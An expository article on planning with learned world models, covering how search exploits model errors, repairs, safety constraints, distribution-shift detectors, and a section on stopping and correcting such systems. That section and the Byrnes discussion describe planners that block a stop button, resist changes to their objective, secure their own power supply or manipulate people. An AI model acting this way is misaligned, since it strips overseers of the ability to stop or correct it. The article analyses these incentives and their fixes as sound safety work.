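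Younger's experiment, by contrast, supports using gradients. His planner uses successive convexification, which replaces the learned model with a linear approximation around the current plan, solves that simpler problem exactly, and repeats this around the improved plan. It includes safety limits as constraints in each problem, whereas CEM and MPPI can only rank or reject sequences they have already sampled. The method finds only nearby improvements, so Younger starts it from a plan found by a small MPPI search.

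The test used a simulated robot that drives to a series of goals among hazards, with each episode ending at the first violation. The model overestimated every planner's reward by about 2 points, where reaching a goal earns a bonus of 1. With a 10-step horizon, the overestimates ranged from 2.05 to 2.19. Younger found no evidence that his optimiser exploits the model more than sampling does. Without the sampled start, successive convexification had the largest overestimate at horizons of 20 and 30 steps.

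The samplers in this comparison also searched hard, using at least 65,536 sequences per round, so the result does not show that any of the planners avoids exploiting model errors. Younger expected some optimism anyway, because the model's estimate of later rewards is biased upward by design. He also built his networks to be smooth, which the linear approximation requires. Agrawal and colleagues found that smoothing a model shrinks the gap for gradient-based planning, so the smoothness of Younger's networks may explain why the two experiments disagree. Younger tested two tasks, with one trained model per setting.

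Unlike the others, his experiment also counted safety violations. Giving the samplers 128 times as many sequences did not make them safer. On the easier task, CEM's violation rate rose from 18% to 26% and MPPI's from 23% to 24%, although with 120 episodes each, both changes may be chance. Most violations followed a plan that the model had predicted would break the safety limit, when the planner had found no better one. When the model predicted that a plan would stay within the limit, a violation followed within the horizon on only about 4 steps in 10,000. Even so, 12 of the 720 episodes (1.7%) for the planner with the sampled start ended in a violation that the model had not predicted.

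### Whether exploitation is avoidable

In the example with worn brakes, the model prefers braking after 0.8 seconds to braking after 0.5 seconds, although the first plan ends in a collision and the second would leave 2.5 metres. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this kind of reversal into a definition. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ is expected to earn if the environment behaves as model $M$ describes, with later rewards counting for less. A true model $M$ and a learned model $M'$ are exploitable if there are two policies with

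$$J_M(\pi) > J_M(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{M'}(\pi') > J_{M'}(\pi).$$

The main theorem is that almost every imperfect model is exploitable in this sense. It holds when there are finitely many states and actions and the set of policies contains at least one policy together with all slight variations of it. The exceptions are models in which the policies have exactly the same ranking as in reality, and cases where every policy is equally good in either the model or reality.

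The proof is based on small changes to a policy. If some change raises the reward in reality and lowers it in the model, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. If no such change exists, the gradients of the real and modeled rewards always point the same way, and the paper proves that the two rewards must then rank policies identically. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent exploitation, because these sets also contain small variations. With a finite list of policies, exploitation is not inevitable, but the paper found no simple condition that rules it out. A similar theorem already existed for badly written objectives.

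The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists. It doesn't say that a search will find the pair, or that the difference matters. The paper therefore also defines a tolerance $\tau$ and ignores reversals unless both differences exceed it. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no such reversal is possible as long as the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a discount factor $\gamma$, is at most

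$$\frac{(1+\tau)+\sqrt{(1-\tau)^2+4\tau/D}}{2} .$$

Here $D$ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any set of next states. For $\tau = 1$ the limit simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{D}$. A model that is never wrong by more than one percentage point is safe in this sense for 11 steps. To be safe for 101 steps, it would have to be 100 times as accurate. Developers can't measure $D$ with a test set, because $D$ also covers states and actions that nobody has recorded. The theorem also doesn't cover continuous states, which vehicles and robot arms have.

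### Repairs and what they cost

Tian and colleagues compared several repairs on the Wall task, with DINO-WM and a single CEM search.

| Repair | Success of the final plan | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – |
| Clipping actions to the range in the data | 52% | Giving up unusual actions |
| Stopping the search early | 56% | Separate problems for choosing the round |
| Penalising disagreement among five predictors | 61% | Training four more predictors |
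| Round-trip check | 76% | A small extra network, 0.2% more planning time |
| Correcting the training data | 82% | Knowing that the data are wrong |

Clipping is the simplest fix, but it can't remove a plan that combines ordinary actions into a sequence the model mispredicts. On the Cube task, where only 3% of planned actions were out of range, clipping left the adversarial rate at 16%. On TwoRoom, clipping cut the rate from 7% to 1%, but success fell from 77% to 70%.

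The penalty for disagreement comes from earlier work on learning from recorded data. In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced MOPO, which trains a policy inside a learned model and subtracts an estimate of the model's uncertainty from every reward. A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. The policy avoids situations that the data don't cover, including harmless ones. The method can still fail where all the models have learned the same mistake from the same data.

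The round-trip check uses the fact that a plan contains actions as well as predicted states. A small network learns from the recordings to infer, from two consecutive states, what the agent did between them. During the search, the planner applies it to the predicted states and compares the answer with the planned actions. On Wall, an overrated plan uses large actions while its predicted states show a smaller movement, so the two don't match. The planner adds the mismatch to the cost,

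$$\tilde c = \hat c + \frac{w}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big\|R(\hat s_{b-1},\hat s_b) - \Sigma a_b\big\|^2 ,$$

where $R$ is the small network, $w$ a weight, $B$ the number of blocks in the plan and $\Sigma a_b$ the sum of the five actions in block $b$. It compares sums because these world models predict one state per block of five actions. Five moves of 1 cm and one move of 5 cm followed by a pause lead to the same state, so no network could tell them apart.

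The check reduced the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 10%. It raised success on Cube from 64% to 79%, or from 70% to 81% with replanning. On Wall, it raised the success of MPPI with JEPA-WM from 56% to 94%. It did not significantly help the six planners with low adversarial rates, and JEPA-WM's success on Push-T fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 separate problems before deciding whether to use the check. The check can't detect an error that the small network shares with the world model. For example, if the brakes have worn since the recordings were made, both networks still predict the old braking force, so the plan passes.

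Other methods keep the search close to behaviour in the data. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) draws its candidates around the action an existing policy would have taken, which reduces exploitation but, according to the paper, does not eliminate it. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds a second description of the goal to the objective and moves the finished plan's actions into the permitted range. On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues went further and planned without the model. They looked up the 30 recorded action sequences whose start and end best matched the task, and executed their average. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when they used the model to choose among the recorded sequences. On Push-T, where the model's scores were more reliable, adding the recordings to the candidates and using the model to choose worked better, raising DINO-WM's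 successes from 62 to 78 out of 96.

Planning is useful partly because it can find routes that nobody has recorded, as in the unfamiliar mazes. Staying near the data gives up some of that benefit.

Developers can instead change the model. One way is to execute the planner's plans, record what happens and train the model on the results. Agrawal and colleagues compared this with adversarial training, which shifts each recorded state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error. The model is then trained to predict the original recorded outcome from the shifted inputs. All the planners in the comparison replanned during execution.

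| Task | Gradient planning, original model | Trained on the planner's own trajectories | Adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Training on the planner's own trajectories helped only on PointMaze, and even there a gap remained between predicted and true distance. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data is not necessarily the cause of the gap. Adversarial training made the predicted cost change more smoothly with the actions, which removed many of the dead ends. It needs twice as many gradient calculations as ordinary training, and shifts that are too large make the model worse. Training on the planner's trajectories also poses a problem for safety-critical systems, because someone has to carry out the bad plans. Agrawal and colleagues did this in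 a simulator, but a simulator can show how a plan fails only if it models the physics that the learned model got wrong.

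## What a human can steer through objectives and constraints

A planner searches for the plan that scores best, so people steer it by deciding what counts towards the score and which plans it must reject. They can do this in four ways.

| What the person supplies | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A goal image | A photograph of the cup on the shelf | The route, and everything outside the picture |
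| A hand-written cost | Seconds taken, plus a charge for grip force | Whatever the formula omits |
| A learned cost | Video frames that people have rated from 1 to 10 | How the network rates unfamiliar scenes |
| A constraint | Stay one metre away from people | What to do when no plan complies |

A goal image needs no programming, but it may also specify details nobody cares about, such as the position of a chair in the background. It also can't express a prohibition. A person can do that with a hand-written cost or constraint, as long as the relevant quantity can be read from the latent state.

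### Penalties and hard limits

The simplest way to discourage an outcome is to add a penalty for it to the objective. Suppose a vehicle's objective adds 1 for each second saved and subtracts 1,000 for a collision. Overtaking would save two seconds and add a collision risk of 0.001. The gain is 2 and the expected penalty is 1, so the planner overtakes. A fleet that did this 10,000 times a day would average ten collisions a day.

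Raising the penalty to 100,000 stops this trade, but the planner would still accept a risk of up to 0.00002 for the same two seconds. A very high penalty also makes the planner sensitive to small errors in the predicted risk. An error of 0.0001 would now count as much as ten seconds of driving time.

With a hard limit, the planner rejects every plan whose predicted risk exceeds, say, 0.0001, however much time it saves. It then picks the fastest of the remaining plans. Someone still has to choose the limit, but they don't have to specify how much saved time would offset a collision.

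Research on safe reinforcement learning mostly uses a budget, which lies between the two. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le b ,$$

where $J^R$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, $J^C$ is the total safety cost it can expect, and $b$ is the budget. A common method turns this into

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J^R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi) - b\big) .$$

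Training raises the multiplier $\lambda$ when the cost is above the budget and lowers it when the cost is below. $\lambda$ acts as a penalty that the algorithm tunes, so a person chooses how much cost to allow instead of how heavily to penalize each violation.

The budget applies to the average across episodes. If each violating step counts as 1, a system with a budget of 2 may cause 200 violations in one episode out of 100 and none in the others. A factory operator who wants to rule out the bad episode also needs a limit on every plan.

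### When no plan meets the limit

A hard limit can rule out every plan. In the braking example, if a pedestrian steps out 6 m in front of the vehicle, every plan ends in a collision. But full braking reduces the impact speed from 10 to 6.3 m/s and the impact energy by 60%. A planner that returns "no solution" and repeats its last action would keep the vehicle at full speed and do far more harm.

When no plan satisfies every constraint, a sensible rule is to drop the task from the objective and pick the plan with the smallest violation. If there are several constraints, the designer has to rank them beforehand, so that the vehicle crosses a lane marking rather than hit a pedestrian. This rule still relies on the same world model, so a separate fallback controller should take over when the model itself is the reason no plan passes, for example because the scene is unfamiliar.

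Huang and colleagues' planner follows the first part of this rule. It searches with a constrained version of the cross-entropy method, drawing 500 action sequences of 15 steps in each of six rounds. When enough sequences stay within the cost limit, it keeps those with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, it ignores reward and keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted cost.

When a sampler finds no admissible plan, its failure doesn't show whether none exists or it drew too few samples. The optimiser in Younger's experiment gives more information, because it can report that no admissible plan lies near the current one. These reports became more common as he widened the margin that the simulated robot had to keep from hazards. On the harder of his two tasks, the share of steps with such a report rose from 0% with no margin to 26% with a margin of 0.5 m.

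Violations on that task rose too, from 13% of episodes with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 m to 43% with 0.5 m, compared with 37% without a margin. Each setting had only 30 episodes, but the difference between 4 and 13 violations is large. The 0.5 m margin apparently made the robot less safe because it so often left no admissible plan. Younger suggests using the optimiser's report to call a fallback controller, which his system lacks.

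### Learning a constraint from failures

In the braking example, the constraint is a formula in metres. A latent state has no coordinate labelled "distance to the nearest person", so developers usually train another network to recognise violations. Huang and colleagues extend Dreamer's world model with a network that predicts the safety cost from the latent state. Younger's network estimates the distance to the nearest hazard, which warns the planner before a violation occurs.

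Such networks make mistakes, and searching through many plans makes those mistakes more likely to matter. Suppose that 250 of 500 candidate plans are dangerous and the network misses 1% of dangerous plans. If its errors are independent, at least one dangerous plan passes in 92% of searches. Dangerous plans are often shortcuts, so the one that passes may well have the best score.

False alarms can also make a planner reject safe plans. Huang and colleagues set their cost limit at 2 for tasks with camera images, although they wanted zero violations. Their network predicts a small positive cost even in completely safe states, so with a limit of zero the planner might have rejected every plan. The planner scales each plan's predicted cost up to the length of an episode. With 1,000 steps per episode, a 15-step plan passes if its predicted costs add up to less than 0.03. This leaves room for small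 errors, but a plan with one clearly predicted violation, which has a cost of 1, still fails.

The network also depends on what the latent state retains. When Huang and colleagues removed image reconstruction from the training loss, the safety cost no longer fell during training. Joint-embedding models, which don't use reconstruction, could have the same problem, but this result doesn't prove that they can't support constraints. Younger's joint-embedding model was trained to predict the distance to hazards, which favored latent states that retained that information. However, its task was easier because its inputs were 60 sensor readings rather than images.

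This kind of training can use many failures. In Younger's data, only 329 of the 3,442 recorded runs for his harder task lasted the full 1,000 steps without a violation. A simulated robot can hit things thousands of times, but a hospital has few recorded failures and must not produce more. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) cites methods that learn a safety boundary from safe demonstrations alone. These methods don't need failures because they keep the system close to the demonstrations, which may also rule out harmless actions that nobody demonstrated.

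People can also specify a constraint by showing the system what to avoid. In *AnySafe* (2025), a user supplies an image of a failure while the system is in use. The method compares predicted latent states with the encoded image, and calibration on labelled examples sets how similar a state must be to count as a failure. This lets a person add a constraint without programming, but only for images that the world model saw in training, so an operator can't use it to prohibit a new kind of accident.

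### What constrained systems have achieved

Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with DreamerV3, the version of Dreamer that it builds on, which has no safety cost.

| Task | Safety cost for | DreamerV3: reward | DreamerV3: cost | SafeDreamer: reward | SafeDreamer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing | Skidding | 775 | 580 | 763 | 0.04 |
| Formula One track | Hitting barriers and fences | 32.2 | 56.4 | 25.3 | 0.43 |

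In car racing, SafeDreamer gave up less than 2% of the reward and almost stopped skidding, but on the Formula One track it gave up 21%. Reward and violations have to be read together, because in many of these tasks a robot that never moves has no violations.

On five navigation tasks with camera images, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier constrained system, with a 94.3% lower score for safety violations. But that figure and the table both come from a version that trains a reactive policy inside the world model and doesn't search at run time. Its success is therefore evidence for using constraints in training, but provides little evidence about constrained planners.

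The versions that plan at run time had mixed results. In a task with moving obstacles, the planner earned more reward than the policy, perhaps because it could predict where the obstacles were going. In a box-pushing task, the policy learned to push faster by wedging the robot's head into a gap in the box, and the planners had difficulty finding this trick. Huang and colleagues also ran a planner with the true simulator as its model. It still had trouble staying safe among the moving obstacles, because it planned only 15 steps ahead and had no estimate of later costs.

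A system can achieve what the SafeDreamer paper calls "nearly zero cost" and still be unsafe. In a driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test drives but had an average cost of 2.2 per drive, where cost is the number of steps spent in a collision or off the road. A learned policy with penalties in its reward arrived 72% of the time, with a cost of 14.1.

Younger measures the share of episodes that end in a violation, which is more direct. In his main comparison, that share was 21% for his planner and 25% for each of two sampling planners, a difference that may be due to chance. His system learned only from recordings, while SafeDreamer could learn from its own mistakes in the simulator.

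His experiment does support one part of the case for planners, which is that an operator can make a planner more cautious by changing one number. He varied the safety margin without retraining the world model, and on the easier task the violation rate fell from 57% with no margin to 7% with a margin of 0.5 m. Average return also fell, from a peak of 1.9 to 0.6. This approach works as long as the margin isn't so large that it leaves no admissible plan.

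Several successors use the safety signal during training instead. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy on imagined rollouts that include a safety estimate at each step. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model with a learned safety signal to train vision-language-action models. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a related method called SafeVLA reduced safety costs while maintaining task success, and some of the results carried over to a real robot. Like Dreamer's policy, these policies have no margin that can be adjusted after training, unless their developers made the margin an input.

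### How subgoals can lose a limit

Long tasks need planners at more than one level. In LeCun's example, a person in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The top level plans in large steps, such as reaching the airport. Its predicted states become goals for the level below, which plans how to get down to the street and into a taxi. LeCun's diagrams include guardrails at every level, but they show only a design, without test results.

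A warehouse robot can break a speed limit if its lower-level planner doesn't take the limit into account. Suppose the operator limits the robot to 1 m/s when people are present. The upper planner predicts only the robot's position every 30 seconds, and its next subgoal is a shelf 36 m away. Reaching the shelf within 30 seconds requires an average speed of 1.2 m/s. If the lower planner's objective contains only the distance to the subgoal, it breaks the limit while pursuing the subgoal as specified. The upper planner can't detect this because speed isn't part of its state.

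The lower planner therefore needs the original limit as well as the subgoal, and it must be able to report a subgoal as unreachable so that the upper planner can choose another. The upper planner also has to divide any limit on total risk among the subtasks, because copying the full limit to each one could let the total exceed it. If a journey is allowed a risk of 0.001 and each of its 20 subtasks uses the full 0.001, the risk for the whole journey is about 0.02.

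### The objection that better search makes a bad objective worse

All of this assumes that people write down what they want. Suppose the vehicle in the braking example is a bus that can brake at any rate up to 5 m/s², and the objective rewards speed but doesn't account for standing passengers. Braking gently from the start, at 2.8 m/s², stops the bus at the required distance after 3.6 seconds, while braking late and hard takes only 2.8 seconds. A poor search might miss the harder plan, but a good search finds it every time, and the hard braking throws the passengers forward. The fault is in the objective, since the world model is accurate and the plan satisfies the constraint.

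In experiments, DreamerV3 skidded for 580 steps of an average race because its reward didn't discourage skidding. Adding a cost for skidding solved the problem, but a person first had to think of adding it.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes extends the objection to much more capable agents. LeCun's 2022 paper proposes a built-in "intrinsic cost" with terms for hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social terms such as pleasure at the joy of people nearby. Byrnes argues that the first three work against human control. If an agent minimises hunger, measured by its battery charge, and predicts that people may not recharge it, it favours plans that secure its own power supply. He says removing these terms wouldn't help much, because an agent that wants to design a better solar cell also benefits from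 resources and from staying switched on.

The social terms are supposed to counteract this, but the paper doesn't say how to compute them. Byrnes guesses that people would rate video frames on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, and that a network would learn to predict the ratings. The agent could then score very well by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin so that they praise it constantly. A strong search would also look for scenes that the network overrates, which is model exploitation with the cost network as the faulty part. Byrnes adds that the critic, the network that estimates future costs, has the same weakness.

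LeCun's answer to such worries is to make guardrails part of the design. In a 2025 post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*, he proposed AI systems that can act only to achieve the goals people set for them, subject to guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails, and said many simple ones, such as not running people over, would also be necessary. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises his view as "safe by construction", with a comparison to aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe.

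The architecture guarantees that the planner's calculation includes guardrails, but not that they describe the right thing. "Don't run people over" comes down to distances and speeds, which engineers can define and check against measurements. There is no accepted formula for empathy or submission, so a network would have to learn them from examples, which introduces the errors of a learned constraint. LeCun's comparison with aircraft also supports a weaker claim than safety "by construction", because aviation relies heavily on testing and on learning from accidents.

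*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply posted on the same day as Byrnes's critique, proposes adding an "altruism controller" to LeCun's architecture. According to the reply, the result would not be provably safe, but neither is training with human feedback or any other practical approach. This is a fair comparison between research programmes, but an operator cannot use it to estimate how often the system would fail.

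Byrnes gives an argument but no experiment. He shows convincingly that the 2022 paper leaves the hard part of its cost module unspecified. His prediction that such an agent would try to escape human control is less certain, and he says only that there are good reasons to expect it. Such an attempt would require a world model that can predict how people will react and a search that includes ways of influencing them, and a planner that moves a cup has neither. For a machine in a factory, the more likely problem is an ordinary omission like the one in the bus example, which the planner exploits because doing so saves time.

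### Stopping and correcting the system

People can only call a system controllable if they can stop it, and a planner may have a reason to prevent this. Suppose a task is worth 100, the world model predicts a 10% chance that someone will press the stop button first, and blocking the button costs 1. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 90, and blocking it has a value of 99. If blocking is among the candidate plans, the planner chooses it, although nobody gave it any goal of self-preservation. In general, it blocks the button when

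$$p\,V > k ,$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance of being stopped, $V$ the value of the task and $k$ the cost of blocking.

Current robot planners don't do this because their models cover a few seconds of arm movement or driving and don't include the stop button. That protection weakens as models begin to include people and their decisions, as LeCun intends. Designers then have three options.

Designers can put an off switch where no action of the system can affect it, for example in a separate circuit that cuts power to the motors. This is the most dependable option for a machine, although a system that could mislead its operators might still influence whether anyone presses the switch.

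People can also change the objective so that being stopped doesn't lower a plan's score. If a plan scores 100 even when someone interrupts it, leaving the stop button alone scores 100 and blocking it scores 99. Alignment researchers call this indifference. The score for an interrupted plan has to be accurate, because if it were 120 instead of 100, the planner would try to get itself stopped. An indifferent planner also gains nothing by repairing a broken stop button.

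A human can also add a constraint that rejects any plan that makes the system harder to stop. The world model must then predict this effect, and a learned constraint would have to recognise it in forms that nobody has labelled.

Correcting the objective raises the same problem. A planner scores the future by its current objective, so it scores a predicted change of objective as a loss and has an incentive to prevent it. To remove this incentive, designers can make the planner score every plan as if its objective will stay the same, and prevent the system from changing the objective itself.

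LeCun's 2022 paper, as Byrnes quotes it, requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so neither learning nor "external modifications" can change it. This stops the agent from weakening its own guardrails but, taken literally, also stops an operator from correcting a faulty one. However, the paper lets another module, the configurator, modulate the cost for different situations, so whoever or whatever controls the configurator has some control over the guardrails.

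In the discussion under his post, Byrnes also raises the concern that if the encoder keeps learning, the same numbers in the latent state may come to represent something else, and a cost module that stays fixed would compute the wrong costs from them. Developers could freeze the encoder while the system is in service and retest every guardrail whenever they update the encoder.

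## Distribution shift and how it is detected

A frozen encoder keeps the meaning of the latent state fixed, but the world can still change. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system works in and those its training data came from. A shift can change how the true state $x$ looks to the sensors, $p(o \mid x)$, how the world responds to an action, $p(x' \mid x, a)$, or which combinations of state and action occur.

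| What changes | In the braking example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Low sun turns the road orange | The braking distance |
| Dynamics | Rain lowers the deceleration from 5 to 3 m/s² | The controls, and sometimes the look of the road |
| Behaviour of others | Pedestrians learn that the vehicle always stops, and step out closer to it | The physics of the vehicle |
| The agent's own actions | The planner swerves while braking fully, which no recorded driver did | The world |

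In the formula, other people's behaviour is part of $p(x' \mid x, a)$, but it has its own row because people, unlike rain, adapt to the agent. A planner can also cause a shift even when the world hasn't changed. This apparently happened with TD-MPC2 when it learned only from recordings and then reached states the recordings didn't cover. Search makes this more likely because it picks unusual actions whenever the model gives them high scores.

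A change in dynamics can be dangerous even when every component works. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², the vehicle needs $10^2/(2 \cdot 3) = 16.7$ m to stop from 10 m/s. The planner still begins to brake 12 m from the obstacle, as it would on a dry road, and 1.6 seconds later the vehicle hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 12} = 5.3$ m/s. To keep the 2 m margin, it would have to start braking at 18.7 m or drive at 7.7 m/s, which brings the stopping distance back to 10 m. Both options require the change to be detected before the vehicle gets close to the obstacle.

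### What a change of colour does

Maes and colleagues changed one property of the Push-T simulation at a time and measured how often three planners still pushed the block to its target. Some of their results:

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Agent colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Agent shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
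| Agent size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

LeWM lost almost all its successes when the background colour changed, even though the task and the physics did not. It performed best on green backgrounds and those close to the original white, and failed on most reds, blues and purples. The target marker in Push-T is green, so Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relies on particular colour contrasts rather than on the geometry of the task. PLDM was just as sensitive to the background, but changing the agent's shape did not reduce its performance.

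The percentages are consistent with 50 attempts per change. If so, DINO-WM's drop from 20% to 10% is a drop from ten successes to five, which could be chance. Changing the size or shape also affects how the agent touches the block, so these aren't purely changes of appearance. The platform can also vary friction and mass, but the results table includes neither, so it can't be used to judge a case like the wet road.

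Even without any visual change, these scores are far below the 94%, 78% and 92% that LeWM, PLDM and DINO-WM reached in the earlier comparison. The likely reason is a shift in the starting positions and goals. In the earlier comparison, they came from expert recordings, as did the training data. Here they came from recordings of random actions, which leave the block and the agent in positions that experts seldom produce. DINO-WM's score was 72 percentage points lower as a result, a much larger drop than any of the visual changes then caused.

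### Disagreement between models

The disagreement among an ensemble of models, which a planner can penalise during its search, can also raise an alarm. Each model starts its training from different random values, so it fills gaps in the data in its own way. The detector

1. gives all $M$ models the same latent state and action;
2. collects their predictions $f_1(s,a), \dots, f_M(s,a)$ and computes the average $\bar f(s,a)$;
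3. measures how far the predictions are from the average,
$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big\|f_i(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\big\|^2 ;$$
4. raises an alarm if $u$ is above a threshold set on familiar data.

The score estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data rather than randomness in the world. It doesn't measure error. Suppose five models learned to predict braking from dry-road data, and their estimates of the deceleration range from 4.9 to 5.1 m/s². Their predicted stopping distances lie within 0.4 m of each other, but on a wet road all five are wrong by more than 6 m. If the models receive camera images, a shiny surface may make their predictions diverge, but so may a freshly painted dry floor, while ice that looks like dry asphalt would not.

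The score can also fail over a long rollout. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested it on the type of world model that PlaNet and Dreamer use. They trained the models on four simulated bodies, five times each, and added an ensemble of five predictors. From each run they took the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They had the model predict 50 steps ahead ten times from each state, then ran the same actions in the simulator to see where the body actually went.

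When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first, as it should be, but it quickly fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states while the error in the body's position kept growing. Rollouts from familiar states also drifted from the simulator, and their disagreement stayed low throughout. The model also overestimated the rewards along its imagined rollouts.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which imagined states are drawn towards regions the training data covered well. For example, a rollout that begins in a skid could turn into an ordinary stop after a few steps. Because the training data covered ordinary stops well, the five predictors agree about them and the detector reports no problem. The evidence for the attractor is a set of two-dimensional plots, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations rather than definitive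 findings. The gap between disagreement and error is better supported, since each average covers 500 rollouts. Berger and colleagues suspect that closing this gap will require changing the latent dynamics, not just improving the uncertainty estimates.

The experiment chose its unfamiliar states by their high disagreement, so it left out states that all five predictors get wrong in the same way, which makes the detector look better than it is. The actions also came from a learned policy rather than a search, which might have selected plans with low disagreement if the objective rewarded it. A designer can fix part of the problem by scoring a plan on the highest disagreement in the rollout instead of the average or the last value. This would catch the rollout that starts in a skid, but not errors that grow from a familiar start.

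### Reconstruction and density scores

Another kind of detector checks whether a state resembles the training data. The simplest version compresses an image, reconstructs it and measures the difference, because a network usually reconstructs unfamiliar scenes badly. Like a reconstruction loss, this measure gives little weight to small objects.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, extend this idea to predicted states. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but doesn't match reality, and distinguish three forms:

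- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the present scene. Shown a new maze, they may place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
- In action-marginalised hallucination, the predicted future barely depends on the action. A planner then has no basis for choosing, because every plan seems to lead to the same place.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, a rollout reaches an impossible event, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

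Hansen and Wang collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks and trained a world model with 350 million parameters, based on the design of Dreamer 4, on 200 of the tasks. Their three detectors need no extra training or examples labelled as wrong. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the state has changed. The second measures how much the prediction still changes during the last steps of its computation. The third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the spread of the results.

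On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each score had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, defined as how much closer the predicted images were to the real ones than a repeat of the last frame. This correlation is strong, but the sequences came from the 200 training tasks. It is also a correlation with image error, and prediction error did not predict planning success well on Push-T. Fast scenes raise all the scores, so they are divided by the typical amount of motion. A detector on a busy road therefore needs a larger raw score before it raises an alarm.

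The first detector may also miss a latent state that represents the wrong maze, because a state that clearly represents a familiar maze should change little when it is decoded and re-encoded. Comparing the decoded image with the camera image would reveal the wrong walls, but only in the present scene, because no camera image of the predicted future exists yet.

A density score estimates how likely a state is, given the data. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, do this for the next latent state given the current one. Their network learns from real transitions as follows:

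1. Take a recorded pair of states, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$.
2. Add random noise to $s_{t+1}$.
3. Train the network to find the direction back to the original, given $s_t$.

At run time, the network receives the world model's prediction. If the network outputs a large correction, the prediction is suspect. Because the network corrects each patch of the image separately, the correction also shows where the error is.

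Alrasheed and colleagues tested the method with DINO-WM on two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. They counted the half of the predictions with the larger errors as wrong and measured how often the method gave a wrong prediction a more suspicious score than a correct one. It did so 80% of the time on Wall and 69% on PointMaze, compared with 65% and 63% for a simple Gaussian density and 50% for guessing. Moving predictions in the direction the method suggested improved nearly all of them, but reduced the error by only 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. The experiments did not include a controller, so the effect on actions is unknown.

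The network is not given the action, which limits the errors it can find. On the wet road, the model predicts that one step of full braking lowers the speed from 10 to 9.5 m/s. That is a normal next state, but it is wrong for full braking on this road. Alrasheed and colleagues treat such wrong outcomes as a separate type of hallucination, but their detector for it, which infers the action from the two states, did no better than chance (0.49). The similar round-trip check of Tian and colleagues did catch many overrated plans on Wall, perhaps because a search picks actions that are further off than those in recordings.

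Planners can use such scores during search to avoid plans that lead to unfamiliar states. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) reports that novelty detection reduced the effects of an imperfect world model on planning in simulated robot manipulation, but helped little on the Wall task. The benefit seems to depend on whether the model's errors occur in familiar or unfamiliar states.

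### Checking a prediction against the next observation

In the wet-road example, the detector must check what actually happened. The surprise score that helps find faulty sensors can do this if an unusually large difference between prediction and observation triggers an alarm. Cao and Bansal use such a signal in a safety filter.

On the wet road, one step of full braking leaves the vehicle at 9.7 m/s instead of the predicted 9.5. An alarm with a threshold of 0.3 m/s would sound after the second step, when the difference has grown to 0.4 m/s. As with the worn brakes, that is too late, because the vehicle is already braking fully and is 10 m from the obstacle.

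A deliberate brake test solves this. If the vehicle brakes for a single step at 20 m and its speed sensor is accurate enough to detect the missing 0.2 m/s, it still has 19.0 m left and needs 15.7 m to stop, so it can brake at once and stop 3.3 m from the obstacle. The test has to happen where a bad result does no harm, such as an empty stretch of road at the start of a trip.

Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, ran this kind of detector on a real one-tenth-scale car. A Dreamer world model predicted the next 15 steps, and the system averaged the prediction errors over these steps and all measured quantities. It did the same for the reward. The system treated a value more than three standard deviations from its recent average as a change.

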